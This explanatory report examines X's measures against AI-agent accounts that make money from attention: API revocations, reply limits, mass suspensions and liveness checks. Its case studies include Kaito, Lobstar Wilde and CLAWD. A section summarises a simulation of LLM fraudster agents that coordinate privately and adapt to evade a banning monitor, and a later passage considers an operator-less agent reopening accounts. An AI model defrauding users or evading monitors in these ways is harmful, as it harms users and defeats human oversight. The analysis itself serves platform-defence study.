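For an agent that raises money, losing API access is usually milder than having its account suspended. The donation address is still on the profile, people can still send tokens to it, and launchpads still pay creator fees. But the agent loses speed, because its operator can copy a few of the model's posts onto X each day but can't answer thousands of people. Revocation would have barely hindered Truth Terminal, since Ayrey was already choosing its posts himself.

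Revocation is more serious for services that depend on X's data. When the agreement ends, the developer must permanently delete all posts and profile information obtained through the API, and X can ask for proof. An agent that uses its fans' replies to remember them could lose much of that memory if its operator complies.

Revocation can also affect agents whose operators have done nothing wrong, unless each developer has registered a separate app. Separate registration probably explains why agents built with ElizaOS could keep posting after X suspended Eliza Labs.

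### The apps that paid for posts

The apps that X cut off in January were part of a line of business called "InfoFi", short for information finance. Shahid (2026), in *X API Ban Kills Kaito and InfoFi Crypto Projects*, explains that they tracked posts, replies and engagement on X and gave tokens or points to users who drew attention to particular crypto projects. The largest was Kaito, which called its points Yaps and ranked users on leaderboards. Kaito says its programme attracted hundreds of thousands of people, particularly in South Korea.

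Kaito paid other people to post from their accounts and was not itself a persona account. Some of those people used bots. Shahid writes that bot networks and low-quality accounts increasingly dominated the leaderboards because Yaps rewarded volume and engagement.

*KAITO Plummets as X Bans InfoFi Rewards*, by Squiffs, reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT examined location data for more than 70,000 InfoFi accounts and found that only 26% were in developed countries. The location data does not show how many of the accounts were bots. People in poorer countries may have written the posts themselves, since small payments are worth more to them.

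Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the ban. His stated reason was that InfoFi had led to "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" (The Block, *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies*, 2026). He expected users to notice an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". He also offered to help developers who had lost access move their businesses to X's competitors Threads and Bluesky.

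Bier's plan relied on the apps needing data from X. Kaito used that data to see who had posted what and how many people had responded, and without it Kaito could not decide whom to pay or run its leaderboards. X did not have to find and suspend hundreds of thousands of participants, since most of them would presumably lose interest once the payments stopped.

The same day, Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, said the company would close Yaps and the paid leaderboards and open Kaito Studio, where brands choose creators and agree with them on what to deliver. Squiffs reports that Kaito had discussed the change with X beforehand. ZachXBT said X had also banned Kaito's 157,000-member community on the site.

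Another company, Cookie, shut down its paid-posting product, Snaps, although it remained an Enterprise customer of the API. Protos' *Nikita Bier causes collapse of crypto InfoFi* quotes Cookie as calling this necessary to protect its "data layer and products". The threat of revocation was apparently enough to make Cookie close Snaps, because its other products needed the data. Some projects had already paid for Snaps campaigns, and Cookie admitted it did not yet know how to settle with them. A third company, Xeet, stopped all its campaigns, according to Unchained.

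Kaito needed data from X to measure attention before it could pay for it. X could not stop a persona account's income in the same way, because donations, creator fees and token prices do not depend on that data. An agent with a memecoin, for example, can make money from attention without anyone measuring it.

### What happened to KAITO

Kaito's token, KAITO, fell within minutes of Bier's post. Published figures for the fall range from about 14% to 21%. *InfoFi's $40M Meltdown* (Noda, 2026) reports the largest figure, and BitPinas' *X Bans InfoFi Apps That Paid Users to Post, Citing Spam Surge* reports the latest reading.

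| Source | Time of reading | Price | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Block | Late morning in New York | $0.59 | 14.5% |
| Squiffs | Same day | $0.56 | 17% |
| Protos | Just after the announcement | Not given | 20% |
| Noda | Within minutes | Not given | 21% |
| BitPinas | Within 15 hours | $0.54 | 20.4% |

The sources disagree less about KAITO's fall than their percentages make it seem. Squiffs reports a 17% fall for the day but also a drop from $0.70 to $0.56 in minutes, which is 20%. The 17% figure probably uses an earlier starting price or includes a partial recovery. BitPinas compares its price with the one 24 hours earlier. By either measure, KAITO had not recovered by the end of BitPinas' 15-hour period, so the fall was more than a brief panic.

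X's announcement almost certainly caused most of KAITO's fall. Monad's token lost about 8% over a day, and some of that may have come before X suspended Monad's account. KAITO lost more than twice as much in minutes, too quickly for the wider market to explain much of it. Cookie's token also fell, by 15% according to Protos and 20% according to Noda, which supports this explanation, though both tokens were reacting to the same news.

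KAITO's 20% drop is a poor guide to how much a suspended AI character's token would lose. X had just made the main product of the company behind KAITO impossible, so traders could reasonably conclude that the company was worth less. A memecoin named after an agent has no product, and only attention supports its price. The price might therefore fall further than KAITO's, or hardly move if other people keep talking about the coin.

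KAITO had also lost most of its value before the ban. The Block puts the value of the token's full supply at nearly $2 billion shortly after its launch in February 2025 and $586 million after the ban. Excluding the loss on the day of the ban, the value fell by about two-thirds in the eleven months before Bier's post. Many users had been angry to learn how few tokens their Yaps were worth, and Shahid also mentions heavy selling by people who had received their tokens for free.

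### Did the spam stop?

No published measurement compares spam on X before and after the ban. A rough figure from just before it comes from Ki Young Ju, founder of the data firm CryptoQuant, who posted on 10 January that bots had produced 7,754,367 posts containing the word "crypto" the previous day, an increase of 1,224%, according to Live Bitcoin News. That implies a more usual level of about 590,000. It is not clear how Ju separated bots from people. Because the count covers a single, extraordinary day, even a large drop by February might have been a return to normal unrelated to the ban.

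X's rules may explain why outsiders have not measured the effect. The Developer Policy forbids anyone to publish measurements of violations of X's policies based on its API or content without X's written permission. Researchers with access under the EU's Digital Services Act follow a separate procedure.

The figures that X does release count removals. In April 2026, Bier said X was suspending as many as 208 bots a minute, or about 300,000 a day, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). That is lower than the rate for 2024, when X told the UK Parliament that it had suspended about 800 million accounts for manipulation and spam, or roughly 1,500 a minute, though the two figures may count different things. A rise in suspensions could mean more spam, better detection or both.

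The ban does not seem to have ended X's spam problem. Less than six weeks after the ban, X restricted automated replies to reduce spam written by language models, and Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes Bier spending 24 hours posting updates on a later campaign against it. InfoFi was only one reason to run a reply bot, so some spam was likely to continue. Yu Hu's experience also suggests that spam is hard to remove while people are still paid to post. He said Kaito had tried stricter eligibility rules and several kinds of filter over the previous year, but low-quality posts had mostly continued across crypto, partly because some competing apps had no entry threshold.

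### Software that never asks for a token

Revoking API access has no effect on an agent that uses browser automation instead, because X has no app registration or token to revoke. X has to judge from the account's behaviour whether a person is running it. If X decides that nobody is, it can only act against the account.

In February 2026, Bier warned that if no human was "tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, "even if you're just experimenting". Social Media Today reports that he advised people to hold off on connecting their bots, or to use the official API if they could not wait. He added that X meant to support legitimate agents, but that doing it properly would take time.

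Bier's advice to use the API makes it clear that his warning was about other kinds of automation. Its literal wording would cover every bot on X, because nobody taps a screen when a program posts through the API. X can identify the developer behind an app and withdraw one permission, but it often cannot identify who wrote a script that works through the website.

Revocation on its own could therefore make matters worse. An operator who loses API access can post by hand, give up or break the rules. If she breaks the rules, a labelled bot with a named owner becomes an unlabelled one that X has to detect. The threat of suspension gives her a reason to post by hand instead, especially if it covers her own account as well as the character's.

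### Replies by invitation

On 23 February, X also restricted how programs can reply to posts through its API. A program may now reply only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. X calls these "summoned" replies. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) gives the same two conditions and says X blocks any other reply. Cubbins reports that Bier called the wider plan "Operation Kill the bots" and said this step would "close the front door".

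The limit applies to the free, pay-per-use, Basic and Pro plans. Enterprise customers and apps that X classes as public utilities are exempt. Ordinary automated posts are still allowed, and people can still reply to anyone by hand. In April, X also removed the ability to follow, like and quote through the API from its cheaper plans.

An AI character on a cheap plan can still talk to people who already know about it, though X separately requires approval for replies written by AI. It cannot reply uninvited to a famous investor's post, which is an obvious way for an unknown account to attract attention. The limit therefore does more to stop new characters from becoming popular than to restrain popular ones. By October 2024, people were mentioning Truth Terminal constantly, so X would have treated many of its replies as summoned under this limit.

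The Enterprise exemption also favours agents that are already rich, much as the licence fee quoted to Eliza Labs would. X still has some reason to trust its large customers, since it presumably knows more about them and can hold them to a contract.

### Ordinary users and personal agents

Some businesses lost useful features to the reply limit. Ordinal, which makes a tool for scheduling posts, told customers they could no longer use it to comment from an account unless that account had written the original post or was mentioned or quoted in it. A company whose staff used to congratulate each other through the tool would now have to do it by hand.

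Mistaken suspensions are more serious. In March 2026, a new spam filter wrongly classified ordinary accounts as spam for about 12 hours, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). Some users said they had only browsed, liked and reposted. Bier said X had restored 99% of the accounts it had suspended by mistake. That figure doesn't show how often X's filters are wrong, because it covers only the repair of one known error.

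Complaints continued through the spring. PiunikaWeb describes appeals that X rejected instantly and a user who said an account with 249,000 followers had been suspended for more than four months. In May, X blocked some long-standing users from posting because their activity looked automated (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In June, Brendan Eich, head of the browser company Brave, suggested that X's anti-bot systems were producing false alarms. PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that the cause was unconfirmed because many affected users had not said which browser they used.

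These are individual complaints, and some of the people making them may have broken the rules. But even a low error rate matters at this scale. At Bier's April pace, an error rate of 1% (a figure invented for illustration) would mean about 3,000 wrongful suspensions a day.

It is also getting harder to tell who is tapping on the screen. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that their users connect. Meta has a competitor, Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up in a month and a half, according to CNA. Someone who asks such an agent to announce a school concert on X is not a spammer, even though no human is tapping on the screen.

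The company behind a personal agent could register an app with X and have each user approve it. Before an app posts for people, X requires it to get their express consent and show them exactly what it will publish. This rule works for an agent that drafts a post and waits for approval, but not for one that posts on its own. X could also disconnect all the company's customers by revoking that one app, and X has a competing product. In February, X launched a server that connects AI models to its API and offered developers credits for xAI's models in return for what they spent. Social Media Today notes that X was promoting Grok as a tool for writing posts while it announced new measures against AI bots.

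If a personal agent uses the website instead of the API, its behaviour may look much like a spam bot's to X. If X suspends the account, its owner could lose far more than the operator of an invented character would. The account may carry her real name, years of conversations and her professional contacts, and under Bier's warning X might suspend her other accounts too.

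## Lobstar Wilde and CLAWD: tokens launched by strangers

X's measures against ElizaOS, Bankr and Kaito each cut off an account or an app. A stranger can create a token named after an AI agent without either, as happened with GOAT. In February 2026, strangers made a token for an agent called Lobstar Wilde and directed its fees to the agent's wallet. A month earlier, scammers had taken over the old name of a popular AI project and used it to promote a token that the developer didn't want.

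Creating a token on Pump.fun costs a few dollars, according to *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*. On Farcaster, a user writes one post that mentions an AI bot called Clanker and gives a name and description for the token. The bot then creates it and sets up its liquidity pool. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) reports that people had made 280,678 memecoins this way by June 2025, less than seven months after the bot's launch. Neither service requires the consent of whoever the token is named after.

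### An agent with $50,000 and an X account

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, open-source software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. Pash, who writes online as pashpashpash, described what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. For weeks he kept the agent away from money and other people, partly because LinkedIn had banned a friend the day after Pash helped him set up OpenClaw. Then he gave the agent a wallet containing $50,000, an X account and access to trading services.

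SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* dates Pash's announcement to 20 February and says he gave the agent the goal of making $1 million. In his own essay, Pash says he told the agent to be itself and have fun.

The account had thousands of followers within hours. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR without asking, named the agent's wallet as the recipient of the creator fees, and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. Neither Pash nor the agent had to do anything to receive this money.

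The strangers may have spent only about $120 on a gift that was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a few days later. Pump.fun issues a billion of each token and sets the opening price as if the token's pool already held 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens. On those terms, the first buyer could get 50 million tokens, 5% of the supply, for about 1.5 SOL including fees, or roughly $120 at the time. This estimate assumes that LOBSTAR launched on the standard terms and that the strangers bought first. The gift visibly connected the token to a famous account, which made any tokens the strangers had kept easier to sell.

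The agent soon strengthened that connection by giving tokens to people who begged for money in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of these people and quote the plea with a mocking remark. Each purchase supported the price, and the posts encouraged trading, which produced more fees.

### The mistaken transfer

On 22 February, a user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR for him and then sent him all the LOBSTAR in its wallet, about 52.4 million tokens.

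Pash traced the error to a crash several hours earlier. The agent had tried to use a tool whose name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the company supplying its language model then rejected every request in that conversation, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent's notes on its character survived because they were in files, but it had never recorded the gift of 5% of the supply. It read the old transcripts and picked up the habit of paying beggars. After buying the tokens for treasure David, it checked its balance, found 52 million tokens and treated them all as the new purchase.

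ForkLog reports a simpler theory from a user on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread the wallet data by a factor of a thousand. Pash's explanation is probably better, since he had the agent's records and the user was guessing from the size of the transfer. Under either explanation, nobody hacked the agent or tricked it into sending more than it intended.

Nobody could reverse the transfer either. X could have suspended both accounts that minute without recovering a single token.

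### How much was the gift worth?

Treasure David received about $40,000 for tokens that SolanaFloor values at $441,000. The gap comes from the way a liquidity pool sets prices.

Suppose a pool holds x tokens and y dollars. (LOBSTAR's pool would have held SOL, but dollars make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The quoted price of a token is y/x. Pools of this type keep the product of the two reserves constant, apart from fees. If someone sells D tokens, the pool then holds x + D tokens, so its dollars must fall to xy/(x + D). The seller receives the difference:

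cash received = y − xy/(x + D) = yD/(x + D)

The paper value of the same tokens is D × y/x. Dividing the cash by the paper value gives:

cash / paper value = 1 / (1 + D/x)

The fraction depends only on the size of the sale relative to the number of tokens in the pool. The price after the sale is the old price multiplied by the square of that fraction.

| Tokens sold, compared with tokens in the pool | Cash as a share of paper value | Price afterwards as a share of the old price |
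|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 98% |
| One tenth | 91% | 83% |
| The same number | 50% | 25% |
| 5 times as many | 17% | 3% |
| 10 times as many | 9% | 0.8% |

Treasure David received $40,000 for $441,000 worth of tokens, or about 9% of their value. If he sold them all into one pool, he sold about ten times as many tokens as it held. The pool would have contained around 5 million LOBSTAR and $44,000, and he would have taken nearly all of the money. A seller can't take out more money than the pool holds, however many tokens he sells.

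The $441,000 figure may be too high. The agent's own post about the mistake put the gift at "a quarter million dollars", and ForkLog says the tokens were worth about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 when it published. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, also gives the lower figure for the time of the transfer. The lower figure seems more likely to be right, because the price rose a lot afterwards. If so, the ratio was 0.16, and the sale was about five times the size of the pool.

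It is also unclear whether he sold everything. Oramas and SolanaFloor say he sold the whole amount within about 15 minutes, but Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, writes that he was reportedly "able to sell only about $40,000", which could mean he had tokens left. If so, D was smaller than 52.4 million and neither ratio describes the pool.

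Pump.fun's standard pool, which starts with 85 SOL and 206.9 million tokens, gives a rough check. At a price that made the gift of 52.4 million tokens worth $250,000, the pool would have held about 17 million tokens and $82,000 in SOL. Selling the gift into it would have brought in about $62,000. The real figure may have been lower because other holders saw 5% of the supply move to a stranger and sold before he did. LOBSTAR's pool may also have been unusually small.

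Other tokens have lost far more paper value just as quickly. When Hunter Biden launched a memecoin called LAPTOP in September 2026, its total value passed $100 billion and then fell by more than 99% within an hour, according to Torpey (2026) in *Hunter Biden’s Crypto Memecoin Launch Went Even Worse Than Predicted*. Nobody could have sold the whole supply for close to $100 billion.

A suspended agent that holds 5% of a token has very little to spend if buyers have stopped putting money into the pool, even if the token's listed price has hardly moved.

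### What the mistake earned

People mocked the agent's post about the blunder, and the mockery led to more trading. Pash says LOBSTAR's market value passed its earlier level within an hour. By the end of the day the account had 17,000 followers and the wallet held more than $300,000, even though the agent had given away its LOBSTAR and paid strangers $500 each for tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial without a phone.

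Creator fees probably supplied only part of that sum. SolanaFloor reports that within 24 hours LOBSTAR reached a market value of about $13 million on $42 million of trading. At $80 per SOL, a $13 million token is in the lowest fee band that Fire Doji lists for Pump.fun, which pays the creator 0.05% of each trade, or $21,000 on $42 million. Trades made while the token was smaller would have paid a higher rate, but the rate would have had to average about 0.6% to produce an extra $250,000. Some of the $300,000 may have been memecoins, in which case it was partly a paper value too.

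If X had suspended the account on the morning of 22 February, the agent would have kept what was left of its $50,000, its 5% of LOBSTAR and its right to the fees. It would not have met treasure David, so it would not have given the tokens away, but that gift also turned out to be profitable for LOBSTAR. A suspension would very likely have reduced the fees without ending them. To prevent the gift, X would have had to suspend the account almost as soon as it opened, before the company had much reason to.

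### CLAWD and the five-second gap

Strangers' tokens also caused trouble for OpenClaw. By January 2026 its developer, Peter Steinberger, was calling it Clawdbot, after at least two earlier names. That month Anthropic told him the name was too close to Claude, and he changed it to Moltbot and soon afterwards to OpenClaw.

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he explains that tokens were already a nuisance before the change. Promoters filled his X notifications with coin addresses and urged him to "claim the fees". They had apparently named him as the recipient of the fees, as LOBSTAR's creators did with Pash's agent, and he refused to take the money. Claiming it would have given traders a reason to believe he backed the coins.

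Steinberger used two browser windows to change the name on X. In one he renamed the project's account, and in the other he was about to give the old name to an empty account to keep anyone else from taking it. In the roughly five seconds between the two clicks, someone using a script took the old name. The same thing happened on the code-sharing site GitHub, where he had renamed his personal account by mistake. The seized accounts began promoting tokens and distributing malware.

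Malwa (2026) reports in *Mentioning 'bitcoin' or crypto on AI agent OpenClaw's Discord* that a Solana token called CLAWD reached a market value of $16 million within hours. Steinberger then wrote on X, "I will never do a coin," and called any project that listed him as an owner a scam. After this denial, the token lost more than 90% of its value, according to Malwa. Early buyers had already profited, while late buyers blamed Steinberger for not endorsing it.

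Cryptonewz's *Fake ‘ClawdBot’ AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash* reports that the token had already dropped to about $8 million, roughly half its peak, when Steinberger issued his denial, and then fell below $800,000. The denial did not cause the first drop, and memecoins often fall this way on their own. The later fall is still better evidence of cause and effect than most of the price changes after suspensions, because the denial removed the main reason for buying.

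The exact timing of the crash is less clear. MEXC's *Moltbot founder denies involvement in meme coins after scammers exploit Clawdbot rebrand* quotes the denial but lists one of the tokens at $8.48 million at the time of writing. That token may have been a different coin, or the crash may have come somewhat later than the other reports suggest.

MEXC says X seems to have taken down the seized account, and Steinberger says friends at X took about a day to sort out the old name. X's power to remove accounts helped end this episode because the account was an impostor, but a day was long enough for the token to rise to $16 million and collapse.

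### Losing the account that can say no

Steinberger could disown CLAWD on X because he still had his own account there. If he had been suspended, traders would have seen the token, the project's familiar name and perhaps a few accounts claiming to be its new home, and nobody could have contradicted them from a recognized account. Steinberger counted 20 fake variations of the Moltbot name while his real accounts were active. An agent that had just disappeared would probably attract more fakes, since its followers would be looking for it.

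Suspending an account also hides its earlier posts, including any denial the operator has made. Screenshots would survive, but scammers can forge them.

Operators have other ways to reach people. Steinberger gave a statement to a news site, which published it on 27 January in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand* (Okoth, 2026), and he could have put a notice on his project's website. These are slower, and speed matters when a token can go from nothing to $16 million in hours. Many buyers will also be on X rather than on the project's website.

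The loss matters only if the operator would have denied the connection. Pash's agent bought the strangers' token and gave it to beggars, and Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, so X would have removed a promoter by suspending either account. Steinberger was unusual in refusing the fees, but he could afford to because he had sold an earlier company for about €100 million.

### Would anyone buy the token?

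A defender of suspension could reply that strangers can still create tokens, but few people will buy them if the real account is gone. Most new tokens fail, and a name alone rarely prevents that.

A second token called CLAWD supports this reply. In the same week, Austin Griffith, who works at the Ethereum Foundation, launched an AI agent that writes its own blockchain programs. Coinranking's *What is clawd.atg.eth (CLAWD)?* says that the agent published its first message on a blockchain rather than on a social network, and that strangers made a token for it within hours. Griffith's agent accepted the token and wrote a program to lock up its share so that it could not sell suddenly. According to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges*, the token reached $40 million, two and a half times the peak of the token Steinberger disowned.

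Many other differences could explain that gap. The two tokens were on different blockchains, and Griffith already had a reputation among cryptocurrency developers. Some traders may also have confused one token with the other, which would have helped both for a while.

*Ansem's $ANSEM Gamble* (Jones, 2026) describes how a token named after the trader known as Ansem rose from a five-figure market value to more than $70 million in two weeks, and attributes the rise to his decision to give away his creator fees. Here too, Ansem's involvement seems to have added far more to the token's value than his name did.

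CLAWD, which Steinberger disowned, is harder to fit into the argument. It reached $16 million without his support, but the scammers had an account and were posting under the project's old name, so it doesn't show that a token can reach that size when nobody who looks official is promoting it. It does suggest that a convincing imitation can be enough for a few hours, which is all the time an early buyer needs to sell at a profit.

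Small tokens can also appear long after the publicity ends. DexPaprika's *SOL/clawd Pool* (2026) lists a "clawd" pool that someone created on Pump.fun on 29 August, seven months after Steinberger's denial. It held about $2,300 and had less than $10,000 of trading on its first day. Solana Compass lists an apparently separate "clawdbot" token with 5,296 holders, a market value of about $43,000 and $75 of trading in a day. If that is the token that once reached $16 million, it has lost 99.7% of its value.

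The reply is therefore mostly right about size. Suspending a real agent should make the typical token launched by a stranger smaller, because the agent can no longer endorse it, buy it or attract new people to it. The likely exceptions are tokens that people buy because of the suspension, such as one whose promoters claim to be raising money for the silenced agent. An honest operator would also most want to disown these tokens.

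X could reduce this risk by choosing a milder measure. If it only revoked API access, or suspended the agent's account but not the operator's own, she could still post a denial. Suspending all the linked accounts would make it harder for her to bring the character back, but it would also leave scammers free to speak for it on X.

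## Removing AI accounts that are cheap to replace

Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde each had one account, which their followers knew by name. X has many other automated accounts, and few readers would notice if a typical one disappeared. The people behind these accounts can also open more. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 of them, and Nikita Bier, then its head of product, posted about the campaign for a day.

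### The July removals

The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported the removals on 25 July. Bier said the accounts had used chatbots to reply to people automatically. According to Search Engine Journal, he explained the next day that most had posted empty "thought-leadership" about artificial intelligence. Their owners wanted to build audiences and then sell promotion to AI companies. He did not mention tokens or donations, but the accounts were making money from attention, as persona accounts do.

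Bier later wrote that X had stopped the attack that night and that users' feeds would improve within 6 to 12 hours. When a user complained that spammers were now writing replies with X's own Grok, he answered that X had blocked that method the day before. He said X usually responded in 12 to 18 hours, and that the same problems would have lasted months at the old Twitter.

He also described one spammer, known for a stock phrase praising a trader, who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the last method. If X had blocked each method within 18 hours, the spammer would have been active only about a sixth of the time. X was probably slower in the earlier months, but the spam apparently made enough money to be worth continuing despite the interruptions.

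All of these figures come from X, including Bier's claim that 99.99% of spam on the site is economically motivated. He gave no figures for how many people saw the replies or how much money the accounts made. The number of accounts removed was small by X's standards. At the rate Bier reported in April, 208 suspensions a minute, X would suspend 42,000 accounts in less than three and a half hours.

### Did the accounts come back?

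Nobody has published a count of chatbot replies before and after July, so it is unclear how much of this spam returned, or how soon. On the day of the announcement, one user told Bier that there seemed to be "millions more left".

In August, X reported a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X described only 200 of them, which had been posting against AI data centres. These accounts seem to have been a separate operation, so they don't show that July's spammers had returned. Gordon K's *End of an Era* (2026) reported that Bier had stepped down by then. In October, Hutchinson cited reports that the bot problem had worsened since Elon Musk bought the company, and suggested that X's own Grok bot accounts might have contributed.

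Earlier purges did not end the problem either. Twitter suspended 70 million accounts in May and June 2018, according to Fortune (2018), and was also blocking 50,000 suspected spam accounts a day at sign-up. The Hindu reported during another purge in April 2024 that bots were still common. Bitdefender compares the 800 million accounts X suspended that year with its roughly 300 million monthly users, a ratio of nearly three to one that is only possible if new accounts cost very little.

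### What a ban costs the owner

A persona's value lies mostly in its followers, who know the character and may look for it elsewhere. A reply bot can reach people who don't follow it by replying to other people's popular posts, and its owner earns more by running more bots. July's accounts fell between the two, because they used other people's audiences to build their own followings.

A simple model shows why this matters. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an account gains 1,000 followers a day and earns $0.01 per follower per day:

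income on day t = 1,000t × $0.01 = $10t

total income over n days ≈ 5n² dollars

The account earns about $50,000 if X leaves it up for 100 days, but about $500 if X bans it on day 10. An owner who opens ten accounts one after another, and loses each on its tenth day, earns $5,000 in the same 100 days. The bans reduce the owner's income by 90% because each new account starts with no followers and is banned during its least profitable period.

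However, some followers may find the new account. If half of each banned account's followers immediately follow its replacement, the second account starts with 5,000 followers, the third with 7,500, and later ones with numbers approaching 10,000.

| Share of followers who return after each ban | Income from ten accounts in 100 days |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 |
| 50% | $13,000 |
| 90% | $36,400 |
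| All | $50,000 |

Even when half the followers return each time, the owner recovers only $8,000 of the lost $45,000. Repeated bans are therefore expensive for a persona's owner unless its audience is unusually loyal. Generic chatbots are presumably near the top of the table, since few people would look for one after it was banned.

Their owners can make up for this by running more accounts. Someone who runs ten at a time and replaces each every ten days uses 100 accounts in 100 days and earns $50,000 again, provided that the accounts don't compete for followers. That is plausible for accounts that leave bland comments under thousands of different posts, but ten copies of Truth Terminal would mostly have divided one audience among themselves.

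Bans are even less effective if income doesn't depend on an account's own followers. An account that earned a flat $50 a day from other accounts' audiences would make $5,000 in 100 days. Ten accounts used one after another, each lasting ten days, would make the same total. The owner would lose only the time between accounts and the cost of replacing them.

The cost of replacing an account determines how quickly X has to suspend it. In the follower model, an account that lasts 12 hours earns $1.25 and one that lasts 18 hours earns $2.81. At Bier's stated response time, the business would fail if a new account cost $3, but would survive if it cost a few cents. An agent whose model costs a dollar an hour to run, the figure Qu and colleagues cite, would lose money if X removed it before about day five, but a simple reply bot costs much less to run.

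The model assumes that income grows smoothly, which is often wrong for memecoins. The token that scammers promoted under OpenClaw's old name reached $16 million within hours, so someone could have made a lot of money from an account that X removed the next morning.

### A simulation of bans

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested bans and two other remedies on a simulated social network. Language models played all the users, 100 ordinary people of different ages and personalities and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters had instructions to trick as many users as possible into sending money, and started with 140 fraudulent posts on topics such as investments, fake jobs and charities. They could post, comment, message users privately and plan together in secret. A recommendation system ranked posts by interest, recency and the author's following.

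Ren and colleagues measured the share of users who lost money and the share of private conversations between a fraudster and a user that ended in a payment. Most models defrauded few users. Several defrauded only 2%, while DeepSeek-R1, the most successful, defrauded 41%. Its share fell to 17% when its agents could no longer coordinate in private.

The fraudsters in the tests of remedies mainly used a weaker model, DeepSeek-V3. In one test, the platform attached warnings to fraudulent posts and private chats. In another, a monitoring model scored how suspicious each account's public activity looked and removed accounts that scored above a threshold. In the third, ordinary users warned one another about fraud.

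| Remedy | Users who lost money | Private conversations that ended in payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warnings | 10% | 50.0% |
| Bans | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users share warnings | 2% | 12.5% |

Bans worked much better than labels. They also cut the share of users defrauded by fraudsters running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 10% to 2%. But the simulation had only 100 users, and the difference between bans and shared warnings was one user. Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half the users took part, which is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the platform finding the fraudsters.

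The monitor caught about three-quarters of the DeepSeek-V3 fraudsters and removed no innocent users. In another test, the platform banned a fifth of the fraudsters in each of five rounds, and the rest studied what the banned ones had posted. As the fraudsters adapted, the monitor's detection rate fell from about 90% to 75%, again without false alarms, so bans were still useful.

These results probably overstate how well bans would work on X, because a banned agent in the simulation apparently never came back under a new name, whereas X's spammers do. Lowering the proportion of fraudsters had a large effect. When Ren and colleagues kept 10 fraudsters but raised the number of ordinary users from 100 to 500, the share who lost money fell from 12% to 1.4%. A platform gets no such benefit from bans if a new fraudster replaces each banned one.

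Having to replace an account might also set back a fraudster less than a persona. DeepSeek-R1 obtained money in 10.8% of conversations limited to 5 rounds of messages and 60.2% of those that ran to 40. Eight 5-round conversations, which total 40 rounds, would produce about 0.86 payments on average, compared with 0.60 from one 40-round conversation, so a fraudster who can easily find new victims loses little by starting over.

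Simulated users are also a weak guide to real ones. When Ren and colleagues gave the ordinary users a stronger model, the share who lost money fell from 11% to 4%, and with an even stronger model it fell to 1%. The headline figures therefore depend heavily on how gullible the chosen model is. Even with no remedy, the share varied between 11% and 15% across tests of the same fraudsters and users. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might make both better fraudsters and warier users.

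The monitor raised no false alarms among 100 users, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 9 million people on a site with 300 million users. The monitor's task was also easier than X's often is, because its targets were trying to steal, while an AI character that openly asks for donations may be doing nothing wrong.

### An agent that nobody runs

X requires a bot to name an account managed by a human. An agent whose operator has died or lost interest, and which pays for its server from a wallet only it has the key to, would break this rule simply by having an account. X could therefore remove it without judging its posts, though there is no known case of X dealing with such an agent. X also makes account holders responsible for the apps they authorize, but this has little effect if the holder is gone.

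However, X would lose its best deterrent, Bier's threat to suspend all associated accounts, because there is no person behind this agent with accounts to lose. X could still remove the agent's account, but could not ask anyone to switch the agent off, correct its behaviour or return a donation.

The rule might lead a patron to take responsibility for the agent. X could then contact her, her own account would be at risk, and she would presumably withdraw if the agent began cheating people. But without the wallet's key or control of the server, she could only end the agent's presence on X. To make sure the responsible person can stop the agent itself, X would have to ask who controls the server and the money, which it does not do under its rules for bots.

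An agent without an operator has no personal reputation to protect. If it could open new accounts by itself, the main limit on its return after a suspension would be the cost of each account, which an identity check raises.

### What identity checks add

In October, X introduced selfie, face and fingerprint tests that it calls "liveness checks". It may send one to any account with unusual or automated-looking activity, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Rijo's *Explaining liveness detection* (2026) defines liveness detection as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically present.

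| Check | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Somebody can use that number | Whether a person runs the account |
| Liveness check | A living person was present at that moment | The person's name, or who writes the posts |
| Identity document | The legal name of somebody connected to the account | Who writes the posts |

Twitter was already asking suspicious accounts for phone numbers in 2018, when it challenged about 10 million accounts a month, according to Fortune. X also uses an outside company, Au10tix, to verify identities for some features, as Hutchinson notes.

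A liveness check hardly affects a human operator with a single persona. Ayrey could have passed one for Truth Terminal in a minute. Liveness checks are a much bigger burden on somebody with thousands of accounts. If each took a person five minutes, 42,000 checks would take 3,500 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

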